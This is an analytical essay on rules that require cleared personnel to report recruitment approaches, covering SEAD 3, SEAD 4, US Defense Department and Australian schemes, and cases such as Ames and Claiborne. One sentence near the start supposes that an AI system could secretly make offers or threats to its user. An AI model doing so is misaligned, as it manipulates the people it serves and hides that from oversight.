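# Duties to report recruitment approaches: how they work against spies, and whether they could work against AI systems

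## How recruitment approaches work and what reporting is meant to stop

A recruitment approach is an attempt to get someone with access to protected information to act secretly for an outside party. The recruiter may use money, friendship, belief, flattery or threats. Governments defend themselves by choosing carefully whom they trust, monitoring their computer networks, and requiring people with access to tell a security office when a foreign contact grows close or someone tries to recruit them. In the United States, Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), a government-wide rule in force since June 2017, imposes this duty on everyone who holds a security clearance or a sensitive position, including contractors. A person's own report about a foreign contact or an approach is called a contact report.

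For much of a recruitment approach, only the recruiter and the target know about it, so a security office can learn of it early only if the target reports it. An AI system could make an offer or a threat to its user just as privately. Whether a similar duty to report could work there depends on how the duty works against human recruiters, which in turn depends on how they recruit.

### One approach, stage by stage

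Intelligence officers recruit spies through a process they call the agent recruitment cycle. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists six steps: spotting a person who could meet an intelligence need, assessing their access and motives, developing a relationship, recruiting them, training and handling them, and passing them to another officer or ending contact. Burkett wrote the article as advice to recruiters, so it describes their side of the process, which targets don't see.

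Suppose a foreign service is after a defense analyst. She is invented, but the steps come from Burkett and from the FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a bulletin about China's military intelligence services that the FBI issued in June 2026 together with the domestic security services of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. (The five countries' intelligence partnership goes by the name Five Eyes.)

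Using the name of a consulting firm, the recruiter advertises for a foreign policy analyst on a job site, and she applies. He ranks the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information, and hers comes near the top. If she told her security office about the firm at this point, she would have nothing to admit beyond an interest in outside work.

The recruiter then interviews her by video, asking about her role and her contacts in government while also assessing her needs. Burkett lists low self-esteem and a sense that nobody values one's work among the key things for a recruiter to discover. Suppose she lets slip that her department has passed her over for promotion and that she has debts. The recruiter praises her and does her a small favor, such as giving advice about a course abroad. Burkett explains the favor by reciprocation, the pull people feel to repay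 what someone has given them. Over further talks he becomes a friend and then a confidant, ideally the only person she feels really understands her. Reporting him would still do little harm to her standing with her employer, but it would now mean turning in somebody she likes.

The firm then asks for something harmless, such as a trial report on regional trade that she can write from newspapers. It pays her, often from the account of somebody she has never met, and the five agencies put the rate at a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report. She has given away no secret, but she may already have broken a rule. *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025), from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), tells current employees to declare all outside work, including gig work, and to get permission in advance. If she didn't, she will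 have to admit that when she reports the approach.

The client now asks for more privileged information, and the conversation moves to an encrypted messaging app. Burkett's example of a classic first request is the internal telephone directory, which is not public but is hardly secret. Once the target has sent it, reporting the contact means admitting that she disclosed something she should not have. If she goes on to pass classified documents, reporting means confessing to a crime.

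Burkett explains the slide by people's desire to act consistently with what they have already done. An officer who has the directory can therefore point to it as proof that the two of them already share information, without resorting to blackmail. He can also ask for something large, withdraw the request before she refuses, and ask for something smaller, which then feels like a concession she ought to match. An honest report must also cover everything up to the day she makes it, so each item she hands over without reporting it adds to what she will have to explain, as does the delay itself.

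This psychology plausibly applies to spies, but that has not been proven. Burkett takes his principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose typical persuaders are salespeople and fundraisers. Cialdini's most dramatic example is American prisoners in the Korean War, who began by admitting that life at home was imperfect and ended by confessing on film to germ warfare. Unlike most targets of recruitment, those men could not walk away or call a security office. The record-keeping benefits of reporting do not depend on experimental evidence.

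Targets therefore have the least to lose by reporting early, when there is also the least to notice. In its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service warns that by the time people realize whom they are dealing with, they have often already shared information they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Recruiters have long tried to delay that realization. The Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence service, told its officers to sound people out with hints, to let any concrete proposal come from the target at first, and to leave themselves a way out in case of refusal. In *Safeguarding our secrets*, its version of the 2026 bulletin, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service says that recruiters may never reveal whom they work for, so that the target can plausibly deny having known. A duty that began only with an open proposal to spy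 would begin too late or not at all, so the American rules also cover close foreign contacts in general.

### Motives, recruits and volunteers

Case officers, the intelligence officers who recruit and run agents, traditionally sort motives for spying under the acronym MICE: money, ideology, compromise and ego. American spies have most often given money as their motive. Burkett cites a Defense Department study by Katherine Herbig in which 47 percent of the spies active in the study's first 32 years claimed to be spying for money, compared with 74 percent of those who came to light in the 1980s. These figures rely on the spies' own accounts and cover only spies who were discovered.

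People motivated by ideology may spy without pay. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years, and her only salary was her American one. Ego covers both flattery and revenge, as with the military officer who lost a promotion because he would not play politics. Compromise means blackmail or some other threat. Burkett writes that CIA training discourages it because coerced spies are resentful and do just enough to avoid punishment. He finds the scheme too simple, and the invented analyst illustrates the problem, since debt, grievance and friendship all influence her at once.

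What a report can achieve depends on the person's motive. Someone facing blackmail can remove the recruiter's leverage by telling the security office the embarrassing fact first, provided the office does not punish them worse than the recruiter would have. Someone who has been flattered can report as soon as they see through the flattery. Someone who believes in the cause, as Montes did, has no wish to report anything.

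The analyst is a recruit, someone an intelligence service sought out, whereas a volunteer offers their services unasked. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington to sell information for $50,000. He intended to do it only once, to avoid bankruptcy. A duty to report approaches could not have stopped him, because nobody had approached him.

What the KGB did after Ames volunteered looks much more like recruitment. Victor Cherkashin, its counterintelligence chief at the embassy, paid him, assured him that the KGB's only concern was his safety, and asked how it could protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames wrote out a list of virtually every CIA source in the Soviet Union. In principle, he could still have reported the contact, but he would have had to admit why he had approached the KGB. So the value of contact reports depends in part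 on how many spies begin as volunteers.

### The approach as a job offer

The June 2026 bulletin was the first of its kind issued jointly by the five agencies, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*. The agencies describe recruiters who post on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or human resources firms, and say these firms are based outside China. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry told The Record that the allegation was "entirely fabricated."

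Recruiters used to message their targets, but now they increasingly post job advertisements and wait for applicants. The Record reports thousands of these advertisements. They make it harder to distinguish recruits from volunteers, because applicants offer their services without knowing what for. An applicant may not think of a job she applied for as an approach, so training that tells people to beware of strangers who contact them would not cover her case.

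Recruiters also target people who don't hold secrets. The agencies name academics, journalists, freelance writers and think tank employees with only indirect access to government information. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises organizations on security, says their insights and contacts can be "pieces of the jigsaw" when an intelligence service combines them with other material. SEAD 3 does not require those who hold neither a clearance nor a sensitive position to report approaches, though the FBI can ask them to.

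NCSC lists warning signs that closely match Burkett's advice to recruiters: heavy praise for the candidate, a supposedly exclusive or one-off opportunity, and a rush to leave the networking site for a more secure channel. It adds that hiring and payment may take only a few weeks instead of several months. That gives the target less time in which reporting is still easy.

British officials have published counts of these approaches, but the counts measure different things. MI5 said in 2021 that fake LinkedIn profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British nationals over five years, according to the BBC's *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets*. A UK government news story instead quotes the agency's head, Ken McCallum, as speaking of over 10,000 approaches, and one person can receive several. In October 2023, McCallum said Chinese spies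 had tried to contact over 20,000 people in Britain online, as reported in The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale*. These figures do not show a doubling in two years, because the earlier count covers one website and every hostile state, while the later one covers China and every online channel. In October 2025, Reuters (2025) reported a more recent figure from McCallum, a 35 percent rise in the number of people under investigation over state threat activity, but this does not count online approaches.

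American figures come from defense contractors, who must send the government a suspicious contact report about any possible foreign attempt to obtain protected information. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2026) found that sending résumés to contractors was the most common method, making up 28 percent of reported attempts. Using experts, including through paid consultations, made up 21 percent, and using partnerships and supplier relationships made up 16 percent. Email was the most common channel, used in 32 percent of incidents. Entities from East Asia and the Pacific were involved in 43 percent of incidents.

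In the résumé cases, the foreign party applies to the company, which is the reverse of the analyst's case. Her experience is closest to the 21 percent. All of these percentages are shares of what contractors noticed and reported. A résumé is probably easier to recognize than a well-paid consulting client who has become a friend, so the true share of paid consulting could well be higher.

### What a report can do

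A contact report can protect the person who makes it. *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing on the rule from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says that prompt reporting gets staff attention and support before a situation escalates. If the analyst had asked a security officer to look into the consulting firm after her interview, the officer might have found a company with no physical address and a website full of broken links, two of the signs that CSIS lists. She could then have dropped the job before doing anything wrong.

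A single report also lets the security office alert the whole department. Recruiters target the friends, family and professional network of the person they first contact, according to CSIS, and they collect mutual acquaintances to make a false profile look genuine. The BBC reported that MI5 worried that once one employee accepts a fake profile, colleagues are more likely to accept it too. In Britain, NPSA's *Think before you link* campaign gives four steps: recognize the profile, realize the threat, report it to the security manager, and remove the contact. Because reporting comes before removal, the security manager can still examine the live connection.

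A report can also expose the recruiter. Once the conversation has moved to an encrypted app, the target has details that outsiders would struggle to get: the name of the cover company, the account that sent the money, and the questions, which reveal what the foreign service wants to know. It is less clear how much exposure damages the service. A recruiter who works through an invented consultancy can abandon it and invent another, so he loses far less than an officer who recruits in person and shows his face.

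None of the agencies says how many approaches its staff's reports have stopped. The five agencies behind the 2026 bulletin say they have identified people who went along with such recruiters, and that prosecutions, job losses and revoked clearances followed. They don't say whether a report led to any of those cases. Support for the three benefits so far comes mostly from sound reasoning about what a report makes possible, rather than from documented results.

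### Reporting on oneself and reporting on a colleague

SEAD 3 also requires people to report certain behavior by others who hold clearances or sensitive positions. Someone who files a contact report knows firsthand what the recruiter said, may gain protection by reporting it, and bears the consequences personally. Someone who reports a coworker, by contrast, sees only outward signs, has to guess what they mean, and puts another person's career at risk.

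Coworker reports can, however, reach spies who volunteer. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year when he paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house and drove to work in a $40,000 Jaguar. Unexplained affluence is on ODNI's list of things to report about others, along with excessive debt, drug misuse and unwillingness to follow security rules. But wealth can have an innocent source, such as an inheritance, and a spy's extra spending starts only after a buyer has paid. ODNI notes that after several espionage cases, coworkers said they had noticed unusual behavior but did not know how to report it, or to whom. People may find a colleague's conduct stranger after an arrest than they did at the time, so these remarks are weak evidence that a clearer procedure would have exposed the spy.

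## What must be reported, by whom and when

The United States has had written rules on what to report, and to whom, since at least 1985. In November of that year, the White House's *Reporting Hostile Contacts and Security Awareness* (1985) ordered federal departments to make their employees report any contact in which somebody sought illegal or unauthorized access to classified or otherwise sensitive information. Employees also had to report any contact that left them concerned that a foreign entity might be trying to exploit them. Both requirements applied whatever the other person's nationality, and whether or not the two had met on duty. In addition, employees had to report every contact with nationals of the Soviet bloc, and of any other country that their department and the FBI had singled out.

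PDD/NSC-12, a presidential directive of August 1993, kept both triggers almost word for word. An official summary, *Security Awareness and Reporting of Foreign Contacts* (1993), has no list of suspect countries, which is unsurprising because the Soviet Union had dissolved less than two years earlier. The summary justifies relying on the employee's own unease by arguing that recruiters almost never approach people out of the blue, and that by the time they ask someone to work for them, that person probably knows that something dubious is developing. The New Zealand service warned of nearly the opposite in 2026, saying that people often realize what is happening only after they have shared too much. If the service is right, a duty triggered by the employee's worry will often begin late.

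SEAD 3, which the Director of National Intelligence put into force as Security Executive Agent (2017), cites PDD/NSC-12 among its authorities. But it replaces the employee's worry with a list of relationships and events that trigger the duty to report. Some of these are easier to recognize than unease, though several are just as hard to identify.

### Who is covered

SEAD 3 applies to anyone who works for or on behalf of the executive branch and either has access to classified information or holds a sensitive position. A sensitive position is one whose holder could do material harm to national security, even without access to classified information. The directive's scope includes contractors, subcontractors, grantees, experts and consultants. It also includes state, local, tribal and private-sector staff with access to classified information, and staff of Congress and the courts if the executive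 branch handled their clearance.

The rule exempts the President, the Vice President and, unless they decide otherwise, much of their staff. It also exempts state governors, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and federal judges appointed by the President. These people are attractive targets for foreign intelligence services, but most of them hold office through an election or a constitutional appointment, so a rule that works by threatening someone's clearance would have little effect on them.

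The duty varies by agency. Agency heads may require more detailed reports than SEAD 3 does, and may replace its procedures with equivalent ones where a mission makes strict compliance impossible. Covered individuals need to report only to the agency that sponsors their clearance or designated their job as sensitive.

### Foreign contacts

SEAD 3 has three triggers for reporting contacts outside work. The first is unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity. A single conversation on any subject is enough. The directive does not specify whose suspicion counts. If it is the employee's, the rule exempts anyone too naive to suspect anything. If it is a reasonable observer's, an employee can break the rule without realizing it.

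Employees must also report any lasting relationship with someone they know to be foreign, if it rests on affection, intimacy or a sense of personal obligation. The duty depends on the nature of the relationship, so it also covers friendships that exist only online. SEAD 3 does not define any of these bonds. A personal obligation could be a loan, or the wish to repay a small favor that Burkett described.

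The broadest trigger is any contact with a foreign national that involves an exchange of personal information. SEAD 3 exempts "limited or casual public contact", but two tourists who tell each other about their children over lunch have arguably had a casual public contact and exchanged personal information at the same time. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *ISL 2021-02* (2021), a guidance letter to contractors, narrows this with a test. Contractor staff need to report such an exchange only if all three of these conditions hold:

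1. They know the foreign national's name and nationality, or learn them afterwards.
2. They gave away something that the public could not be expected to find out and that they would not willingly make public.
3. The contact is recurring, or they expect it to recur.

These conditions exclude tourists, but they also exclude some recruiters. Anyone who hides his nationality fails the first condition, and a stranger who learns all about an employee's debts in one evening fails the third if neither expects to meet again. The letter applies only to contractor staff who hold a clearance or are being considered for one. Government employees have to rely on whatever guidance their agency provides.

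Each agency sets separate rules for contacts that are part of someone's job. For contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency exempts contacts that occur solely as part of official duties, unless they have led to affection or obligation.

### Attempts to obtain secrets

The clause closest to a recruitment approach covers "attempted elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion, or enticement" to obtain classified information, or other information that a law specifically protects from disclosure. The wording is identical in the lists for Secret and Top Secret holders, and it applies regardless of the means used. It does not require whoever makes the attempt to be foreign or human.

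The clause applies only to certain information, so it covers a request for a classified document but not a request for an essay based on newspaper articles. It therefore misses most of what a recruiter does in the early stages, when he deliberately asks for harmless things. The word "attempted" is also hard to apply, because elicitation means drawing out information through seemingly ordinary conversation, and the person being questioned has to judge whether a question was a ploy or mere curiosity.

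Contractor staff who look up this clause may also find the wrong paragraphs. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *SEAD 3 Industry Reporting Desktop Aid*, a two-page table of what to report, matches attempted elicitation and blackmail to the SEAD 3 paragraphs on applying for foreign citizenship.

A neighboring clause requires covered individuals to report any contact outside their official duties in which the media seek classified information, even if they refuse the request. The directive defines media broadly enough to include anyone who publishes information on national security, so the clause would cover a recruiter posing as a writer for a small policy website as soon as he asked for something classified.

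### Colleagues

Covered individuals must report signs of sudden wealth in other covered individuals, like those that might have exposed Ames. They must also report alcohol abuse, criminal conduct, misuse of government property or computer systems, apparent mental health problems that may affect someone's ability to protect secrets, and any other activity that raises doubts about whether a person should keep their eligibility.

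The list does not include foreign contacts. An employee who discovers that a colleague has been hiding a relationship with a foreign official would have to report it under the catch-all, or as an unwillingness to comply with the rules. Both readings are reasonable, but it is strange that coworkers have to work this out from a directive so focused on foreign contacts.

### When to report, and what to include

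SEAD 3 requires covered individuals to report an activity before they take part in it or, failing that, as soon as possible after their involvement starts. Advance reporting suits things people plan, such as holidays abroad, foreign bank accounts and weddings, but nobody plans to be the target of an approach. Covered individuals have five business days to report an unplanned day trip to Canada, but SEAD 3 sets no number of days for reporting an approach, even if a stranger has tried to blackmail them. They must only report it "as soon as possible".

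The deadline for reporting a relationship is even harder to determine, because the reporting period starts when the involvement does, and few people could name the day an acquaintance became a bond of affection. After the first report, the employee must update it only if the nature of the contact changes significantly.

An appendix lists what each kind of report must contain, so far as the details are available and applicable. For an attempt to obtain secrets, the employee gives:

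- the dates, and the names of the people involved
- what happened, and how the other side made contact
- any electronic address
- the type of information sought
- the background and the current state of the matter

Someone who knows only a contact's alias and email address can still file a proper report. A person reporting contact with a foreign intelligence entity names the service and the individuals involved, describes anything suspicious, and estimates how likely further contact is.

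The form for a continuing relationship instead covers the foreign national's name, citizenship and occupation, the type of relationship, how long it has lasted, how often the two are in contact, and its current status. It has no entry for what the foreign national tends to ask about. A security officer who reads it will learn that an employee has a close friend abroad who works in consulting, but may not learn that the friend keeps bringing up the employee's job.

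### The contractor rule

SEAD 3 covered contractors from the start, and a rule in the Federal Register (2020) later added its requirements to the manual that governs companies with classified contracts. Most of it became binding on companies under the Defense Department's supervision in August 2021. As of July 15, 2026, the manual's reporting section, 32 CFR 117.8 (eCFR, *Reporting requirements*), still referred contractors to SEAD 3. Earlier that year, *The NISPOM Rule*, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's web page on the manual, still referred readers to the 2021 guidance letter.

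The contractor rule also requires the company to report suspicious contacts with its cleared employees. Its definition of a suspicious contact is wider than the matching clause in SEAD 3. It includes efforts by any individual, regardless of nationality, to elicit information from a cleared employee, and it does not specify that the information must be classified. It also includes any contact which suggests that a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit the employee. This is an altered form of the 1985 idea, because the test is what the contact suggests, whether or not it worried the employee.

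The company can report only what it knows, and it learns about private conversations mainly from its staff. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (2021) therefore gave contractor staff more concrete examples in a pamphlet, such as a business contact who wants information beyond the scope of the contract, or a friend who asks about coworkers and job duties. It advised them to report any suspicious conversation, because elicitation can be subtle and a friend's request can seem harmless.

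Reports go to the government agency that supervises the company's security, which for most defense contractors is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. If the company learns of actual, probable or possible espionage at one of its sites, it must also write promptly to the nearest FBI field office. It may phone first, but it must follow up in writing even if the FBI shows no interest. Companies must also report adverse information about their cleared employees, but not rumor or innuendo.

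### The Defense Department's list

The Department of Defense's Directive 5240.06, *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2011), instead lists reportable acts one by one. The 2011 version had 53 items in three tables: 24 on foreign intelligence, 10 on international terrorism and 19 on computer networks. It covers all of the department's military personnel and civilian employees, with or without a clearance. GlobalSpec's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2020), a standards catalogue entry, lists an August 2020 revision as current. *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024), from the department's Center for Development of Security Excellence, a training center, still cites the directive as binding.

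Several items on the 2011 list cover the kinds of tactics that Burkett advises recruiters to use. Personnel must report attempts to place them under obligation through special treatment, favors, gifts or money, and attempts to lure them into compromising positions. They must also report any suspicious request for department information, including requests on social networking sites. These items apply whether or not the information is classified, so they cover much earlier stages of the recruitment cycle than SEAD 3's clause on elicitation.

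Other items are so broad that it is hard to see how anyone could comply fully. The list includes "unwarranted work outside of normal duty hours" and volunteering for duties beyond one's normal scope to gain access to more secrets. People can be punished for failing to report either of these, but not solely for failing to report a colleague's unexplained wealth, although wealth would have been a better clue to Ames than working late. Aftergood (2011) objected in *Defense Employees Told to Report Suspicious Activities* that the directive effectively deputized millions of employees as informants.

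The directive is more precise than SEAD 3 about where a report should go. Personnel report to their organization's counterintelligence staff. If none are available, they tell their security officer, supervisor or commander without delay. That person, and only that person, has 72 hours to pass the report on. Personnel who have missed their training still have to report.

### Australia's contact reporting scheme

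The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the country's domestic security service, runs a national contact reporting scheme that collects reports from federal and state bodies. Under the Victorian Government's *Protocol for reporting suspicious contacts*, which feeds into the scheme, state employees should report contact with anyone, foreign or not, if it seems suspicious, unusual or persistent in any way, or if it becomes ongoing. This threshold is unlike any in SEAD 3.

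So an Australian official does not have to know the other person's nationality or decide whether a bond has formed. The information involved need not be secret either, since the protocol treats anything outside the public domain as potentially useful to a foreign service. But reporting depends on what each employee finds unusual, and a good recruiter works hard to seem normal.

Victoria has a more practical rule for contacts at work. Employees need not report an official meeting if there are formal minutes of the discussion, but they should report anyone who then seeks social contact outside such meetings, whether by an invitation, an email or a message on a networking site. The rule is easy to apply, and it prompts a report when a recruiter tries to turn a professional contact into a private one.

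A Victorian employee also has to summarize the conversation, including any specific questions or areas of interest, and report what the two people agreed to do next. On the American form, employees give comparable detail about attempts to obtain secrets, but not about friendships. The Victorian Government wants reports even when the employee has disclosed nothing, because the reports can reveal wider patterns.

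Australian bodies word the duty differently. In *Reporting changes*, the federal vetting agency, AGSVA, lists suspicious, unusual, persistent, regular or ongoing contact with foreign nationals among the things security clearance holders should report. The South Australian Government extends the duty to suspicious contact with any person or group, and the Tasmanian Government's *Ongoing suitability assessment* expressly includes Australians. AGSVA also asks about matters that SEAD 3 does not cover, including major changes of religion and new support for a political cause. Australia is no more exact than the United States about timing. The Department of Home Affairs' *Declarable circumstances* requires clearance holders to report changes "as soon as reasonably practicable".

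### Three contacts

Suppose an engineer with a Secret clearance at a defense contractor goes to a conference on her own time. She talks about sensors with a foreign professor for ten minutes over coffee, and they swap business cards. This is casual public contact, and her card shows nothing that isn't on her company's website, so she has nothing to report. Then he asks about the range of a sensor she works on, which is classified. He may be trying to elicit secrets, or he may be asking an ordinary professor's question without knowing that the answer is classified. SEAD 3 requires a report only if he was attempting to obtain classified information, and she cannot know whether he was. The pamphlet's advice to report any suspicious conversation is more useful to her than the directive. If he invites her to dinner the next day, SEAD 3 still does not clearly require a report, whereas a Victorian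 official in her place should report the invitation.

In the online consulting example, the invented defense analyst applied for a part-time job and found herself working for a foreign service. She is a civilian employee of the Defense Department with a Secret clearance. In her video interview, she tells the recruiter about her debts and the promotion she missed, which is personal information by any ordinary standard. If he has introduced himself as a foreigner, SEAD 3 already requires her to report him. If he has passed himself off as an American, the directive still literally covers him because he is a foreign national, but she could hardly comply when she had no way of knowing that the duty applied.

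His advice about a course abroad may create a personal obligation under SEAD 3. The advice fits the Defense Department's item on favors better, if she sees it as an attempt to put her in his debt. The trial report on regional trade contains no secrets, so the elicitation clause does not apply. If she held a Top Secret clearance, but not if she held a Secret one, she would also have to report direct involvement in a foreign business and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. Each payment for a report could stay below $10,000 for a long time, and SEAD 3 does not specify whether to add the payments together.

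The elicitation clause probably still does not apply when he asks for the internal telephone directory, unless some law forbids releasing it. It certainly applies once he asks for a classified document. SEAD 3 is therefore clearest late in the approach, when she has the most to lose by reporting. The Defense Department's list can prompt a report sooner because it includes favors and suspicious requests, which come earlier, but only if she recognizes them for what they are.

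The romance is the simplest of the three. A technician with a Secret clearance meets a woman from abroad at a language class. A chat after class is casual contact. Once they are seeing each other regularly and talking about their private lives, he has exchanged personal information with a foreign national he expects to meet again, and intimacy makes his duty to report clear. He may not be sure whether the duty began with the second date or the fifth, but after six months he could hardly claim that it hadn't begun. He must also report any significant change in the relationship, such as an engagement.

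If she were American, or said she was, the technician would not have to report the relationship itself, even if they married. A Top Secret holder, by contrast, must report a spouse or live-in partner of any nationality. If a foreign service sent an American to befriend the technician, SEAD 3's rules on relationships would not require him to report her until she asked for something secret or he had reason to suspect whom she worked for.

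### People who have left

SEAD 3 uses the present tense to define a covered individual as someone who performs work for the government or another listed body, and it does not mention former employees. If the analyst loses her job, she keeps her knowledge and is still bound by her promise to protect classified information. But on a plain reading of SEAD 3, she no longer has to report that a consulting firm has offered to pay for her expertise.

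The federal layoffs of 2025 put many people in this position at once. They needed work, and intelligence recruiters now advertise on job sites. NCSC addressed its 2025 warning about online targeting to former as well as current employees, but the warning was only advice. Losing a clearance, the penalty named in SEAD 3, also matters less to someone who has already lost the job that required it.

Whether other people must report on someone who has left a cleared job depends on the rule. Under the contractor rule, a company that learns something damaging about a cleared employee must report it even if the employment has ended, so a former contractor could be the subject of a report without having to make one. SEAD 3's duty to report colleagues extends only to other covered individuals. A current employee who hears that a laid-off friend is writing papers for a mysterious consultancy therefore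 has no clear duty under that clause to mention it. If the friend then asks for classified material to put in those papers, the employee must report the request under the elicitation clause, which covers requests from anyone.

SEAD 3 does not settle whether its definition covers an employee on paid leave before a layoff takes effect, who is probably already looking for her next job. She performs no work, which is the test in one part of the definition, but she may still hold a sensitive position, which is the test in another.

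Australia's rules leave a similar gap. According to AGSVA, a clearance becomes inactive once its holder has no employer to sponsor it. NGM's *Foreign spies are trying to recruit Australians online* says ASIO advises former clearance holders to report suspicious online profiles to their agency's or company's security manager, but someone who has been laid off may no longer have one. People without a suitable security contact can report directly to ASIO through its online portal.

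## Penalties for silence and protection for those who report

Suppose the hypothetical defense analyst refuses when her consulting client asks for the internal telephone directory. She has given him nothing protected, and he stops writing. She still has to decide whether to tell her security office about him. If she does, she will have to admit to an outside job she never declared and discuss her debts with people who can question her clearance. If she keeps quiet, probably nothing will happen, but her silence will count against her if her employer finds out later.

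Let c be what reporting costs her, q the chance that her employer discovers the approach if she says nothing, and F the penalty she would then face. Silence costs her qF on average, so reporting pays when

c < qF

Suppose the chance of discovery, q, is 5 percent, the penalty, F, is 100, and the burden of reporting, c, is 8, in whatever units she uses to weigh a lost career against an unpleasant month. The expected penalty for silence is 5, which is less than the burden of reporting, so she stays silent. She would report if the security office made reporting easier and cut c to 4, if q rose above 8 percent, or if F rose above 160. In the formula, doubling the chance of discovery has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity.

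An approach that the target refused leaves few traces, so q is low. Her employer could still learn of it, possibly years later, from another target of the same firm, a captured recruiter or a defector. When the East German intelligence officer Werner Stiller defected to the West in January 1979, he exposed about 30 suspected agents, including an engineer who had passed on documents from his job at IBM until 1973. The relevant q is therefore the chance of discovery over a whole career, although people may think only about the next few months. Recruiters try to make F look small. Around 1970, an East German officer promised a West German that if he were caught, the service would look after his career and, if necessary, get him out of prison through a prisoner exchange.

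The formula leaves out loyalty and anger, which lead some people to report even when doing so leaves them worse off. It also assumes that the target gains nothing by staying silent. If she had accepted the work and expected to gain g from continuing, she would be better off reporting only when c < qF − g. With g at 10, the right-hand side is −5, so she would report only for a reward worth more than 5. If the recruiter has made the same offer to several colleagues, q also depends on whether one of them reports it.

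### What silence costs

Under SEAD 3, agencies may respond to a failure to report with administrative action, up to loss of the clearance. Because many jobs require a clearance, losing it can be a heavy penalty even though no court is involved, but it is a lighter one for somebody about to retire.

Military personnel risk heavier penalties than civilians for failing to report. The Department of Defense made failure to report most of the foreign intelligence items on its 2011 list punishable under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers disobeying orders and regulations. The maximum for violating a general regulation is two years' confinement and a dishonorable discharge. The department's civilian employees face workplace discipline for the same failure. F can therefore be very different for an officer and a civilian who share an office and ignore the same approach.

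For civilians, criminal law matters mainly once they lie. Clearance holders must periodically answer questions about foreign contacts, and a knowingly false answer to a federal investigator can bring up to five years in prison. Someone who meant only to keep quiet about an approach may therefore have to either admit it late or commit a crime by lying.

Candace Claiborne, a State Department office manager with a Top Secret clearance, chose to lie. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former State Department Employee Sentenced for Conspiring with Chinese Agents* (2019), she failed to report repeated contacts with two Chinese intelligence agents. Over five years, they gave her and her family tens of thousands of dollars in gifts and benefits, including a furnished apartment, a monthly stipend and tuition at a fashion school. She gave them copies of internal documents on subjects such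 as economics and visits by dignitaries. She wrote in her journal that she could "Generate 20k in 1 year" with one of the agents, the kind of gain that g stands for.

Claiborne told a co-conspirator that the agents were "spies", but she misled the State Department's background investigators and the FBI about them. After investigators contacted her, she told her co-conspirators to delete evidence. In July 2019, a judge sentenced her to 40 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and fined her $40,000.

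The Bay Area radio station KALW (2019) reported that, according to prosecutors, a State Department employee had ignored her responsibility to report foreign contacts. Prosecutors did not charge her for failing to report. The U.S. Department of Justice's *State Department Employee Arrested and Charged With Concealing Extensive Contacts* lists the first charges as obstructing an official proceeding and making false statements to the FBI. She later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States. None of these offenses requires proof that a document was classified, so prosecutors can use them when an espionage charge would be hard to prove.

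Claiborne's sentence is a poor guide to what the analyst risks, because Claiborne took gifts, handed over documents and lied. The analyst has refused the approach, and nobody has questioned her yet. Her penalty, F, starts with the loss of her clearance and would approach Claiborne's only if she also lied.

### What a prompt report earns

SEAD 3 names a penalty for failing to report but promises nothing to people who do. It tells agency heads to analyze the reports they receive, take "appropriate action" and share relevant information with security and law enforcement officials. An employee who reads only this directive could reasonably conclude that reporting is dangerous.

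The credit for reporting comes from Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which took effect in the same month and guides the officials who decide whether someone may hold a clearance. Under its guideline on foreign influence, failing to report a foreign association when required counts against a person, while promptly reporting contacts, requests or threats from abroad counts in their favor. Under its guideline on personal conduct, people who have concealed something get credit for promptly trying, in good faith, to correct the record before anyone confronts them with the facts. They also get credit for steps that make them less vulnerable to exploitation or duress, which often include telling their employer.

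If the analyst reports the client within days of refusing him, she can claim all of this. Her undeclared job still counts against her, but adjudicators should consider that she reported it voluntarily and answered their questions fully. If she waits until an investigator asks about the consulting firm, she can no longer correct the record unprompted.

Still, these are only factors in an overall judgment, and SEAD 4 requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favor of national security. The analyst therefore cannot know how much her candor will help her. If she trusts her security office, she may put c at 4 and report. She may put it at 8 and say nothing if she has heard about a colleague who reported a contact and lost his access. The government could reduce this uncertainty by promising that nobody will lose a clearance merely because a recruiter approached them and they reported it promptly.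 The promise need not cover other problems the report reveals, such as debts large enough to be a concern anyway. But the analyst's debts are part of what she is afraid to discuss, so a promise this narrow might not persuade her.

SEAD 4 also governs only clearances and does not bind prosecutors, so it gives little protection from prosecution to anyone who has already handed over classified information.

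### Blackmail

A blackmail target who tells nobody has to keep meeting the blackmailer's demands. Telling the employer first weakens the blackmailer's hold, though he may still be able to reveal the secret to a spouse, the police or a newspaper. How much reporting helps the target depends on how the employer treats the secret.

For decades, the US government's policy on gay employees helped blackmailers. Executive Order 10450, which President Eisenhower signed in 1953, listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for removing federal employees. Officials defended the removal of gay employees partly by arguing that they were open to blackmail, but the policy created much of that vulnerability, because a gay employee who reported a blackmailer could expect to lose his job. In 1995, Executive Order 12968 barred adjudicators from drawing any inference from sexual orientation alone. SEAD 3 cites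 both orders among its authorities.

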